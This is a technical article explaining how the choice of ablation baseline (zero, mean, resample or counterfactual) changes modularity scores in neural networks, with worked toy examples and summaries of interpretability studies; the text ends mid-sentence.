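# How the choice of ablation baseline changes measured modularity in neural networks

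## Ablation baselines and the modularity scores computed from them

Ablation means replacing the activations of chosen parts of a trained neural network during a run to see which of the network's abilities depend on those parts. Researchers use it to test for modularity, which means that separate parts of a network serve separate tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compare this approach to neuropsychology, where damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere can severely impair a patient's language and leave formal reasoning intact.

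Unlike tissue destroyed by a lesion, a disabled unit in an artificial network still passes a value to the units after it, and the researcher has to choose that value. This value is the ablation baseline. It may be zero, an average, or a value taken from another input. A part of the network that looks independent of a task under one baseline can look essential to it under another.

### What it means to replace an activation

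A neural network is a stack of layers, each with many small units. A unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight fixed by training, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. This result is the unit's activation, which varies with the input even though the weights stay the same. When the part under study is a group of units, its activation is the list of their activations. In transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the usual parts are attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary units that work on one word at a time.

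To replace an activation, the researcher runs the network on an input x and swaps the chosen part's output, a(x), for another value, ã(x). The earlier layers compute as usual, and the later layers carry on from ã(x) with their usual weights. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the notation of causal inference for this step: do(A = ã) means that the researcher has set A by hand, so that A no longer depends on whatever comes before it. The effect of the ablation is the difference between the network's output under do(A = ã) and its output on an undisturbed run of the same input.

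### Wiring and function

One way to look for modules needs no runs at all. Treat the units as points and the connections as lines, and look for groups with many lines inside them and few between them. The standard score for this structural modularity is Newman's Q:

Q = (1/M) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δ(gᵢ, gⱼ)

Here M is the number of connections in the network, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are connected and 0 if not, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability that they would be connected if the network were rewired at random with each unit keeping its number of connections. The last factor is 1 when the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Q therefore measures how far the connections within groups exceed what would be expected by chance. With g groups of equal size, Q is at most 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups.

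A high Q does not guarantee functional modularity, which is the degree to which separate parts serve separate tasks, regardless of how they are wired. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two groups of 100 neurons. Each group received its own handwritten digit, and the network had to return one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even. This task requires the groups to exchange only one bit. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that were present. For this design, Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p), which ranges from 0 when all of these connections are present to 0.5 when none are.

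They scored each group's specialization in its own digit in three ways: by retraining a readout from the group, by searching for the weights that suffice for one digit, and by correlating the group's activity across inputs. The retraining and correlation scores began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections were present. The weight-search score rose at lower Q, but only slightly until about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which by the formula means roughly 18% of the cross-connections, the groups could show little or no specialization. This result comes from one small architecture, but the reason for it is general. A count of connections doesn't measure what passes through them, and a few connections can carry everything that one group uses from the other.

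Observing activations is also not enough to tell which neurons affect the output. Han and colleagues give the example of a model choosing between "is" and "are" after "The key on the table" or "The keys on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to the two nouns without affecting the verb. To find out whether the verb depends on a neuron, one has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the verb changes.

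### The four baselines as formulas

D denotes the reference distribution, the set of inputs from which a mean or resampled activation is taken. π(x) denotes an input paired with x that differs from it in one relevant respect and has a different correct answer. The formulas below for the common baselines are from Li and Janson (2024), *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, rewritten in this notation.

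| Baseline | Replaced activation ã(x) | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing of the part's output | What varies between inputs and what is constant |
| Mean | Average of a(x′) over all x′ in D | The part's average level on D | Every difference between inputs |
| Resample | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | What is constant across D, and the usual spread of values | The link between the part's value and the present input |
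| Counterfactual | a(π(x)) | Everything that x and π(x) have in common | The respect in which they differ, with the opposite put in its place |

A hypothetical unit has an activation of 10 after a plural subject and 4 after a singular one, in a dataset with equal numbers of each. For the input "The keys on the table", zero ablation changes the activation from 10 to 0. Mean ablation changes it to 7, a value the unit never takes without intervention. Resample ablation leaves it at 10 half the time and changes it to 4 the other half. Counterfactual ablation, with "The key on the table" as the paired input, always changes it to 4.

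With mean ablation, the later layers receive no evidence about the subject's grammatical number. With counterfactual ablation, they receive evidence for the wrong number, so accuracy should fall more wherever the unit matters. Some researchers instead pair x with a neutral input, which lacks the relevant information and does not point to another answer. Resample ablation needs many draws. McGrath and colleagues used patches from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the method deleted a layer's contribution on average, but with a large variance from patch to patch.

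Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the distribution and preserve the information that is constant across it. They count this as an advantage because it lets a researcher isolate one language task and leave generic grammar processing in place. For example, if every sentence in D is an English sentence of the same form, a part that signals "this is English" still does so after the ablation.

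Zero ablation removes a unit's entire activation, but zero is an arbitrary baseline. For a unit whose activation is normally between 4 and 10, 0 is off-distribution rather than neutral, and later layers may never have received it from that unit in training.

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can do harm by deleting information about x that the later layers needed or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Zero, mean and resample ablation are what they call total ablations, because the replacement does not depend on x. All three delete all the information the part carried about x, so any difference in damage between them must come from what they insert. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because a(π(x)) still depends on x and may preserve some of that information.

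"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" measures the spoofing effect in GPT-2-small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The comparison uses optimal ablation, which sets a component to whichever constant does the least damage on the task. For the median attention head or MLP block, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore did about nine times as much damage as removing the component's information required. The choice of baseline also changed which components ranked as most important. Rankings under mean or resample ablation had a rank correlation of about 0.83 with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.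 The gap in damage is too large to ignore, although optimal ablation is not a neutral baseline, since its constant is chosen to minimize damage on the task.

### One name for two procedures

Researchers use the term "resample ablation" both for replacing an activation with one from a random input and for replacing it with one from a paired input. *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour, takes the replacement from a randomly selected input in the dataset. *The Hydra Effect* follows that usage, as does *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which shifted the activations along a batch of 25 inputs so that each input received another's. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "Resample Ablation" as a name for moving activations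 from a corrupted prompt into a run on its clean partner, and Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use the term for replacing an input's activations with those from its paired counterfactual.

Miller and colleagues' usage falls between resample and counterfactual ablation. Their corrupted prompts for indirect object identification keep the sentence templates of the clean prompts but fill them with three different names, drawn independently of the clean prompt. Below, resample ablation means a random draw and counterfactual ablation means a paired input, regardless of the original paper's wording.

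### Four scores from one table

For each of 46 tasks, Han and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered most to it, then ablated them while the model worked on a different task. The within drop is the accuracy lost when the two tasks belong to the same domain, such as addition and subtraction, and the cross drop is the loss when they belong to different domains. The within-to-cross ratio is the within drop divided by the cross drop. They did not test a task's neurons on that same task, because an effect there would be trivial.

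Li and Subramani work with circuits, subsets of a network's parts that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Their specificity gap for task A is

gap(A) = (loss on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average loss on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits)

and a gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than anyone else's. The ratio holds the ablated part fixed and compares tasks. The gap holds the task fixed and compares parts, and it does use the case that Han and colleagues leave out.

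The following accuracies, in percent, are invented. The network does two arithmetic tasks and one language task.

| Ablated neurons | Baseline | Addition | Subtraction | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 96 | 90 | 94 |
| Addition's | Mean | 66 | 70 | 92 |
| Agreement's | Mean | 92 | 88 | 70 |
| Addition's | Zero | 56 | 60 | 79 |
| Agreement's | Zero | 72 | 70 | 50 |

Under mean ablation, addition's neurons have a within drop of 90 − 70 = 20 points, measured on subtraction, and a cross drop of 94 − 92 = 2 points, measured on verb agreement. The within-to-cross ratio is therefore 10, and the specificity gap for addition is (96 − 66) − (96 − 92) = 26 points. Under zero ablation, the within drop is 30 points, the cross drop is 15 points, the ratio is 2, and the gap is 40 − 24 = 16 points. Although the network and neurons are the same, someone who reported only the ratio would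 describe strong modularity under mean ablation and weak modularity under zero ablation.

Zero ablation does more damage in every cell of this table and still gives the lower ratio. Suppose a baseline lowers accuracy on every task by the same k extra points because the inserted value disrupts the later layers in general. The ratio W/C then becomes (W + k)/(C + k), which approaches 1 as k grows. The specificity gap does not change, because k cancels as long as no accuracy has hit the floor. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the cross drop is small. If verb agreement had been 93 instead of 92 under mean ablation, the ratio would have been 20. A one-point change corresponds to two answers on a test set of 200 questions, the size Li and Subramani used.

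### The baseline as a hidden argument

All four scores rest on a single quantity, the accuracy lost on task B when part P is ablated. Written in full, it is

drop(P, B; b, D) = acc(B) − acc(B with P set to baseline b, computed on D)

and the usual notation leaves out b and D. "Part P is independent of task B" is therefore an unfinished sentence. The finished one would be, for instance, "accuracy on B does not fall when P is set to its mean over English sentences with a singular or plural subject". Only zero ablation does without a D. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value and the reference distribution, together with the metric, among the choices that researchers often leave implicit. Miller and colleagues go further and conclude that the task a circuit has to perform itself depends on the ablation used to test it.

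The reference distribution can change even within a single score. When Han and colleagues test addition's neurons on verb agreement, they take the replacement values from the paired agreement sentence, and when they test the same neurons on subtraction, they take them from the paired subtraction problem. Li and Subramani, in the part of their study that uses mean ablation, likewise average over the corrupted inputs of whichever task they are testing. This helps keep the values plausible for the task, but it can prevent the cross drop from detecting a dependence. Suppose addition's neurons have an activation of 3 on every agreement sentence, and later layers depend on that value. The mean over those sentences is 3, and so is the value on any paired sentence, so ablation changes nothing and the cross drop is zero. Zero ablation, or a mean over all kinds of text, which might be 5, would change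 the activation and could reveal the dependence.

### Three things a researcher may want to know

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and its activations mix together the information that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. This example helps separate three questions we can answer from a drop in accuracy, depending on the baseline.

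Pruning a network or removing an ability from it requires knowing whether a part can be deleted. Zero ablation tests this directly, because a unit set to zero adds nothing to the sums in the next layer. A part that contributes to any of the three pieces of information may fail the test. If the network still works after the ablation, it can do without the part, but it may still use that part normally. McGrath and colleagues ablated single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often increased its contribution, making up for some of the loss. They used resample ablation, so this caution also applies to baselines other than zero.

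Mean and resample ablation instead test whether the task uses information that varies in the part, but only for variation that occurs in D. If D contains only English sentences about landmarks, a part that tracks the language will appear irrelevant, though the same part may turn out to matter if D also includes Italian sentences.

The narrowest question is whether the task uses one particular distinction. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests for the identity of the landmark, and using "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead tests for the language. (An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap, but the researcher checks the output against a hypothesis's prediction.) Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend paired prompts because they allow precise experiments and tend to disturb the network less. They also note that a swap between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe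 Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that handle which leader it is but misses any part that makes the answer a country.

This matters most for modularity when the cross drop is zero. Under counterfactual ablation, a zero cross drop means that addition's neurons do not supply the distinction between singular and plural that the agreement task depends on. The task may still need those neurons for something that both sentences of each pair share, as with the neurons stuck at 3. Whether neurons that supply only a constant belong to the task's module depends on how the module is defined, and in practice researchers often settle this implicitly when they choose a baseline.

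## A toy network in which the baselines disagree

Two small examples, constructed rather than trained, can be worked by hand and show how the same unit can look shared under one baseline and separate under another. In both, sign(z) is +1 when z is positive and −1 when z is negative. When z is zero, the two answers tie, which counts as 50% accuracy.

### Example 1: a task that needs only a constant

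Every input contains two independent variables, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The reference distribution D is uniform over the four possible inputs. The unit under study has activation h = 4 + a. In task A, the correct output is a, and the network computes sign(h − 4). In task B, the correct output is b, and the network computes sign(2b + h − 4), where the term 2b comes from a second unit, g.

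Without ablation, the network gets everything right. On task A, h − 4 equals a. On task B, the sum is 2b + a, and a is too small to outweigh 2b, so the task doesn't use the information in a. It still needs h to stay near 4, because the fixed −4 in its formula cancels the constant part of h.

Zero ablation sets h to 0. On task A the answer becomes sign(−4), which is −1 whatever a is, so it is right half the time. On task B the answer becomes sign(2b − 4). Since 2b − 4 is either −2 or −6, this answer is also always −1 and right half the time.

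Mean ablation sets h to 4. The output on task A is then a tie, while the output on task B is sign(2b), which is always right. Resample ablation sets h to 4 + a′, where a′ comes from a random input. The answer on task A is then a′, which is right half the time. The answer on task B is still always right, since 2b outweighs a′ just as it outweighed a.

For counterfactual ablation on task A, the paired input has the opposite a, so h becomes 4 − a and the network is wrong every time. For task B, the paired input has the opposite b but the same a, so h does not change. Task B accuracy would stay at 100% even if the paired input also had the opposite a.

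| Baseline | Value of h | Answer on A | Drop on A (points) | Answer on B | Drop on B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Always −1 | 50 | Always −1 | 50 |
| Mean | 4 | Tie | 50 | b | 0 |
| Resample | 4 + a′ | a′ | 50 | b | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 4 − a on task A, 4 + a on task B | −a | 100 | b | 0 |

Zero ablation makes h look like a unit shared by both tasks, while the other three baselines make it look like a unit that serves only task A. The specificity gap also depends on the baseline. If we treat g as task B's circuit and h as task A's, ablating g lowers task B's performance by 50 points under zero or mean ablation, because the network then answers sign(a). Ablating h lowers it by 50 points under zero ablation and by 0 under mean ablation, so task B's gap is 50 − 50 = 0 under zero ablation and 50 − 0 = 50 under mean ablation.

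Task B tolerates any constant between 2 and 6 in place of h. Zero is outside that range, so zero ablation damages performance on the task. If the constant part of h had been 1.5 instead of 4, and both formulas had subtracted 1.5, zero would have been within the tolerated range and all four baselines would have given the same result, that task B does not need the unit. The result of zero ablation depends on how far zero is from the unit's usual values, compared with how large a change the task can tolerate.

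Li and Janson prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best single constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its damage is an average of theirs and cannot be lower than the smallest. On task A, every constant causes a 50-point drop, so that drop measures the loss of information. On task B, the best constant causes no drop, so the entire drop under zero ablation is spoofing.

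Real language models contain units much like h. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the typical one, with values that hardly depend on the input. The largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting these few activations to zero at one layer reduced the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

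The constant does not always matter this much. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. Setting them to their means left both figures unchanged. The paper found no clear indicator of which models would collapse. In the terms of the example, one cannot tell from a large constant how wide a range the later layers tolerate, so one has to run the ablation to find out.

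### Why task A loses 50 points or 100

Task A depends on h under all four baselines, but the measured size of that dependence differs. Li and Janson give a similar toy case, a classifier that sees only two inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Mean ablation makes the classifier give each label a probability of one half, which is sensible when the component's information is gone. Counterfactual ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on the other input, so the classifier is certain of the wrong label.

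Resample ablation lowers accuracy on task A by 50 points, the same as mean ablation. Half of the draws leave h unchanged and the other half reverse the answer, whereas mean ablation produces a tie on every input. Accuracy cannot distinguish the two cases. The loss that Li and Janson use could, because it is infinite for a confident mistake and finite for an even split. In the forum thread *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation to resample ablation?*, one reply defends mean ablation for this reason, arguing that resampling biases the model towards a particular corrupt output.

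Using paired inputs for both units doubles task B's specificity gap, from 50 points under mean ablation to 100, because reversing g makes every answer on task B wrong. The network is no more modular than before, so the larger gap mostly reflects a difference in scale. Comparing figures from different papers can therefore mislead if their baselines differ.

### Example 2: a dependence that the pair conceals

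In the second network, the unit c is 0 on half of the dataset's inputs and 1 on the other half. Task B again asks for b, which is +1 or −1, but the network now answers sign(b × c). This gives the correct answer, b, when c = 1, but it gives 0, a tie, when c = 0. The test set for task B contains only inputs where c = 1, so the network is always right on it.

The network does depend on the switch, since it cannot do the task with the switch off. Zero ablation turns the switch off and lowers accuracy by 50 points. Resample ablation turns it off half the time, so accuracy is the average of 100% and 50%, a drop of 25 points. Mean ablation sets c to 0.5, which makes the product 0.5b. This has the same sign as b, so accuracy does not drop. Counterfactual ablation takes c from another task B input with the opposite b. That input also has c = 1, so c stays the same and accuracy does not drop.

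The two zeros have different causes. Mean ablation does change the unit, and it halves the product b × c, but accuracy depends only on the product's sign. A researcher who measured the product would see this reduction, and would find the same average product under mean and resample ablation. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant replacement if the later computation is linear in the activation and the error is a squared distance, but that it can be arbitrarily poor in a strongly nonlinear network. In the toy network, the product is linear in c, but the step that takes its sign is nonlinear.

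Under counterfactual ablation, no measure of the output would detect this dependence, because the swap changes nothing in the network.

The results also depend on the mix of inputs in D. If a fraction p of the dataset has c = 1, resample ablation causes a drop of (1 − p) × 50 points, while mean ablation causes none for any p above zero. At p = 0.1, the drops are 45 and 0 points. If D contains only task B's own inputs, p is 1 and resample ablation causes no drop either, so only zero ablation would reveal the switch.

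Mean ablation can also find a dependence that zero ablation misses. Suppose the same network also does a task C, on which it answers sign(b − 3c), and researchers test this task only when c = 0. Task C depends on the unit staying silent. Zero ablation leaves c at 0, so accuracy doesn't change. Mean ablation changes the answer to sign(b − 1.5), which is always −1, so accuracy falls by 50 points.

| Baseline | Drop on B, tested at c = 1 (points) | Drop on C, tested at c = 0 (points) |
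|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 50 |
| Resample | 25 | 25 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 |

Trained networks can also show this reversal. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two baselines in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found ablation to zero significantly less damaging than ablation to the mean. This may be because many units in such networks output zero on most images, so the mean would be an unusual value for them, as on task C.

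### What a pair has in common

The problem with the pair in Example 2 also arises in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". One is to change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Swapping activations between the two prompts then finds parts that track which name is the indirect object. But both prompts repeat a name, so a part that detects the repetition, regardless of which name is repeated, has the same activation in both and looks irrelevant. Finding that part requires a prompt without the repetition, such as one whose second sentence begins with "Alice".

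Suppose a pair's two activations are a(x) and a(π(x)). Write s for their average and d for half of their difference, so that

a(x) = s + d and a(π(x)) = s − d

The swap turns s + d into s − d, reversing the sign of d and leaving s unchanged. In Example 1, a pair for task A has s = 4 and d = a, so the swap reverses everything the task uses. In Example 2, a pair for task B has s = 1 and d = 0, so the swap changes nothing. The unchanged s can carry information that varies a lot across the wider dataset, as c does.

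A drop of zero under counterfactual ablation can therefore mean either that the later layers did not respond to the change in the unit's activation, or that the activation did not change. Comparing the two stored activations distinguishes these cases. If their difference d is close to zero, the experiment has not tested the unit, and the result shouldn't count as evidence of independence.

Using a different pair of inputs can fix the test. In Example 2, taking the replacement from an input with c = 0 increases the drop on task B to 50 points. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations for exploring a network, because these narrow down what each part tracks. For confirming a hypothesis, they recommend a wide distribution of prompts that varies everything the hypothesised circuit depends on. By their advice, researchers should use the wide distribution to confirm that two tasks use separate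 parts.

### Mean plus deviation

Both examples follow from a single way of writing the activation:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average of a(x) over D and δ(x) is the deviation of the present input from that average. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, use this decomposition to explain the difference between two baselines in their study of attention heads in reasoning models. Zero ablation removes both terms, and mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x). The same notation extends to the other two baselines.

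| Baseline | New activation | Change from a(x) | Average squared change in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −μ − δ(x) | 17 |
| Mean | μ | −δ(x) | 1 |
| Resample | μ + δ(x′) | δ(x′) − δ(x) | 2 |
| Counterfactual | μ + δ(π(x)) | δ(π(x)) − δ(x) | 4 on task A, 0 on task B |

The last column uses Example 1, where μ = 4 and δ(x) = a. In general, if the test inputs come from D and σ² is the variance of the activation over D, the average squared change is μ² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resample ablation. (When several units are resampled, their values can come from one input or from different ones.) The size of the change doesn't reliably predict the damage. Counterfactual ablation changes h far less than zero ablation does but damages task A twice as much, because it moves h to exactly the value that represents the opposite answer.

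When μ is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are the same operation, so they should agree closely in models whose units average near zero and less closely elsewhere. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) found this pattern. When μ is large and δ(x) is small, the part acts almost like a fixed bias. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) relays Neel Nanda's argument that zeroing an attention head that always adds 100 could hurt the model badly, even though the head's output carries no information about the input.

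The constant term also affects how large a task's circuit appears. In a forum comment on circuits for a coding task, Caples explains that zero ablation would require the circuit to include the features that signal "this is Python", because only mean ablation leaves them in place. Similarly, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits chosen under zero ablation needed more components to perform well. If two coding tasks both rely on the Python features, their circuits will overlap on those features under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

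Park and colleagues' own results show how hard a drop under zero ablation can be to interpret. In a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, they zeroed a few heads taken from circuits for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model's scores on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark all fell to 0. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the equivalent ablation lowered none of the four scores by more than 2.4 points, and two of them rose. Zeroing removes μ along with δ(x), so the collapse in the smaller model could come from a missing constant, as on task B in Example 1, just as easily as from components that mathematics and trivia share.

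They chose zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely, and they claim only that it tests this. Their prompts differ so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that a suitable D is hard to construct. In a pilot with mean ablation, removing five reasoning heads lowered the score on one mathematics benchmark from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five heads from the base model's circuits. They take this as a sign that the mean baseline distinguished poorly between the two groups. That may be right, but the drops could also be equal because the task uses the information in both groups.

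### Where each baseline goes wrong

The decomposition describes what each baseline does to the unit but not how the rest of the network reacts, and that reaction can also hide a dependence. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical example, which it calls somewhat unrealistic, of a network with three modules trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The network normally relies on the first two modules. When the second outputs zero, the network uses the third instead and does almost as well. If the second module's mean output is zero, zero and mean ablation both trigger this backup, and the second module looks unnecessary. Resample ablation replaces the module's output with a plausible but wrong value, and performance falls significantly.

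The same appendix describes a network that estimates a number. One of its modules is unimportant on the tested inputs, but setting that module to its mean raises the network's estimates. Mean ablation therefore makes the module look useful where the estimates are already too high, and improves the score where they are too low. Such an improvement is a negative drop, which would lower a cross drop when averaged with others and could make a set of neurons look more specialized than it is.

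In the table below, a baseline hides independence when the drop is larger than the task's use of the part's information justifies. It inflates independence when the task relies on the part but the drop is too small or absent.

| Baseline | Hides independence when | Inflates independence when |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The task needs only the part's constant output, and zero is outside the range the task tolerates (Example 1, task B) | The task needs the part to be silent, and it already is on the test inputs (task C); or silence triggers a backup |
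| Mean | The mean is a value the part never takes, and later layers misread it (task C) | The mean falls on the right side of a threshold (Example 2, task B); or the task relies on a value that is constant across D |
| Resample | D includes inputs from outside the task, whose values mislead later layers (task C) | Many draws match the original value, which dilutes the drop (Example 2, task B); or the task relies on a value that is constant across D |
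| Counterfactual | The pair differs in more than the intended respect, and the extra difference disrupts the task | The part has the same value in both inputs of each pair (Example 2, task B) |

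## Disabling clusters of neurons by setting them to zero

Setting a group of units to zero is the closest imitation of a brain lesion. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to measure modularity in trained networks, used this method to look for specialized groups of neurons in image classifiers that were not designed to be modular. It also lesioned random groups of neurons as a control, to guard against misleading damage. Later work kept the random control but changed the baseline and what the control has to match.

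### Finding clusters and removing them

To find candidate groups, Hod and colleagues turned each network into a graph with one node per neuron. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node represented all the outputs of one filter. One version set the strength of the link between two neurons to the absolute value of the weight connecting them, a method that requires no data. Another used the squared rank correlation between the two neurons' activations over a set of images.

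An algorithm called spectral clustering then divided the graph into k groups. It looks for a division with a low normalized cut:

n-cut = ½ Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the lines leaving group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strengths of all lines attached to its members. They set k to 16 for smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because layers at different depths tend to represent different things, they split each group by layer and disabled the pieces one at a time. "Cluster" below means one of these single-layer pieces.

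The lesion set every weight into or out of the cluster's neurons to zero. Zeroing only the incoming weights would leave each neuron with a constant activation that depends on its bias, a fixed number added to its weighted inputs. Zeroing the outgoing weights as well keeps this constant from reaching the next layer, so the lesion has the same effect on that layer as zero ablation.

They computed two scores from each lesion:

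importance = acc(intact network) − acc(lesioned network)

class range = maxᵢ Δᵢ − minᵢ Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the accuracy lost on images of class i. A high importance score means that the network needs the cluster for something. The class range is closer to a test of modularity, because it asks whether the cluster matters more for some classes than for others.

Like the specificity gap, the class range does not change if removing the constants lowers accuracy by the same number of points in every class. But zero ablation can also create a class range where there is no specialization. In Example 1, zeroing h makes the network answer −1 to every input on task B. Accuracy falls by 100 points on inputs whose correct answer is +1 and does not change on the rest. The class range is therefore 100 points, the maximum, even though h carries no information about b.

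### Clusters against random groups

For each cluster, Hod and colleagues also lesioned 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer. They summarized the comparison with a Fisher statistic and an effect measure. The Fisher statistic is (−1/n) Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the percentile of cluster i among its random groups, and a low percentile means a higher score than most of them. If clusters were no different from random groups, the statistic would be about 0.98. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + r), where x is the cluster's score and r is the mean score of its random groups. It ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference. A value of 1.2 corresponds to a cluster score 1.5 times the random groups' mean.

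The table gives the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

| Network and dataset | Fisher, importance | Effect, importance | Fisher, class range | Effect, class range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 0.701 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 0.84 | 0.527 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 2.12 | 0.407 |
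| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.49 | 0.790 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.13 | 0.957 |

In all five convolutional networks (VGG and ResNet designs), the Fisher statistic for importance is above 0.98, so removing a cluster did unusually heavy damage more often than expected. But in three of the five, the average effect is below 1, and in the CIFAR-10 network it corresponds to about half the damage of removing a random group. Both can be true because the Fisher statistic gives most weight to the lowest percentiles, so a few very important clusters can raise it even if the typical cluster matters less than a random group. Clusters whose removal improved accuracy also counted as 0, which lowers the average effect.

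Hod and colleagues found little evidence of specialization when they measured the class range. Almost no condition gave significant results, and the average effect was below 1 for every network and clustering method in their main experiments. Lesioning a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly across classes than lesioning a random group did.

They did find specialization with a method that involves no lesion. For each cluster, they computed an image that excites its neurons as strongly as possible. In most conditions, a single image could excite a cluster more strongly than a random group of neurons. They also trained small networks to give the last digit of the sum of two half-width digits placed side by side. Almost all the first-layer clusters they visualized responded mainly to one half of the image. They conclude that clusters perform coherent sub-tasks that don't correspond to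 the classes. Like other evidence from activations alone, these results don't show that the rest of the network uses the neurons in that way.

Hod and colleagues also asked whether clusters look important only because they group redundant copies of the same neuron. They trained the CIFAR-10 network without dropout or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), because both encourage redundancy. The average effect on importance rose from between 0.68 and 0.96, depending on the clustering method, to between 0.99 and 1.05. They take this as evidence that redundancy is not the whole explanation. But removing dropout also makes zeroed neurons more unusual for the network, because dropout sets neurons to zero during training.

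They present their method as a way to screen for groups that deserve closer study. The results support that use, but they don't show that the clusters are modules, because each network had only one task and the measure that could have separated parts of that task detected almost nothing.

### What a group of equal size leaves uncorrected

Removing 20 neurons from a layer of 64 will probably hurt a network whichever 20 they are. Comparing a cluster with a random group of the same size from the same layer corrects for this generic damage and for some layers being more fragile than others, but not for how far the ablation moves the activations. For a single unit with mean activation μ and variance σ², the average squared change under zero ablation is μ² + σ², and two groups of equal size can differ greatly in both terms.

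Suppose that ten neurons in a cluster each have a constant activation of 4, and ten neurons in a random group each have a constant activation of 1. A unit in the next layer receives input from all of them with a weight of 0.5. Zeroing the cluster lowers that unit's sum by 20, while zeroing the random group lowers it by 5. If the network tolerates a change of up to 10, only zeroing the cluster does damage. The cluster then looks more important than a random group of equal size, although neither group carries any information about the image. Zeroing can also understate a cluster's importance, since zeroing mostly silent neurons changes very little.

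Such differences are plausible because clusters are not random groups of neurons. Clustering by weights groups neurons that are strongly connected to one another, and strong incoming weights can produce large activations. Clustering by correlation groups neurons that vary together, so the changes caused by removing them can add up in the next layer, whereas the changes from removing a random group would partly cancel.

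Mean-ablating both the cluster and the random groups would remove the μ² term. One could also choose random groups whose average squared activation matches the cluster's, or build the control from the change that the ablation makes.

### Controls that match the size of the change

Kousar and Zia took the third approach in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches as a sequence. Each block adds its output, a list of numbers called channels, to a running total called the residual stream.

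They used mean ablation with 256 reference images. If x is a block's output and x̄ its average, this adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. Their control adds the same numbers as Δ but assigns them to different channels, using one fixed shuffle for all images. The control therefore changes the residual stream by the same amount at the same place, but the change no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They define the content effect as

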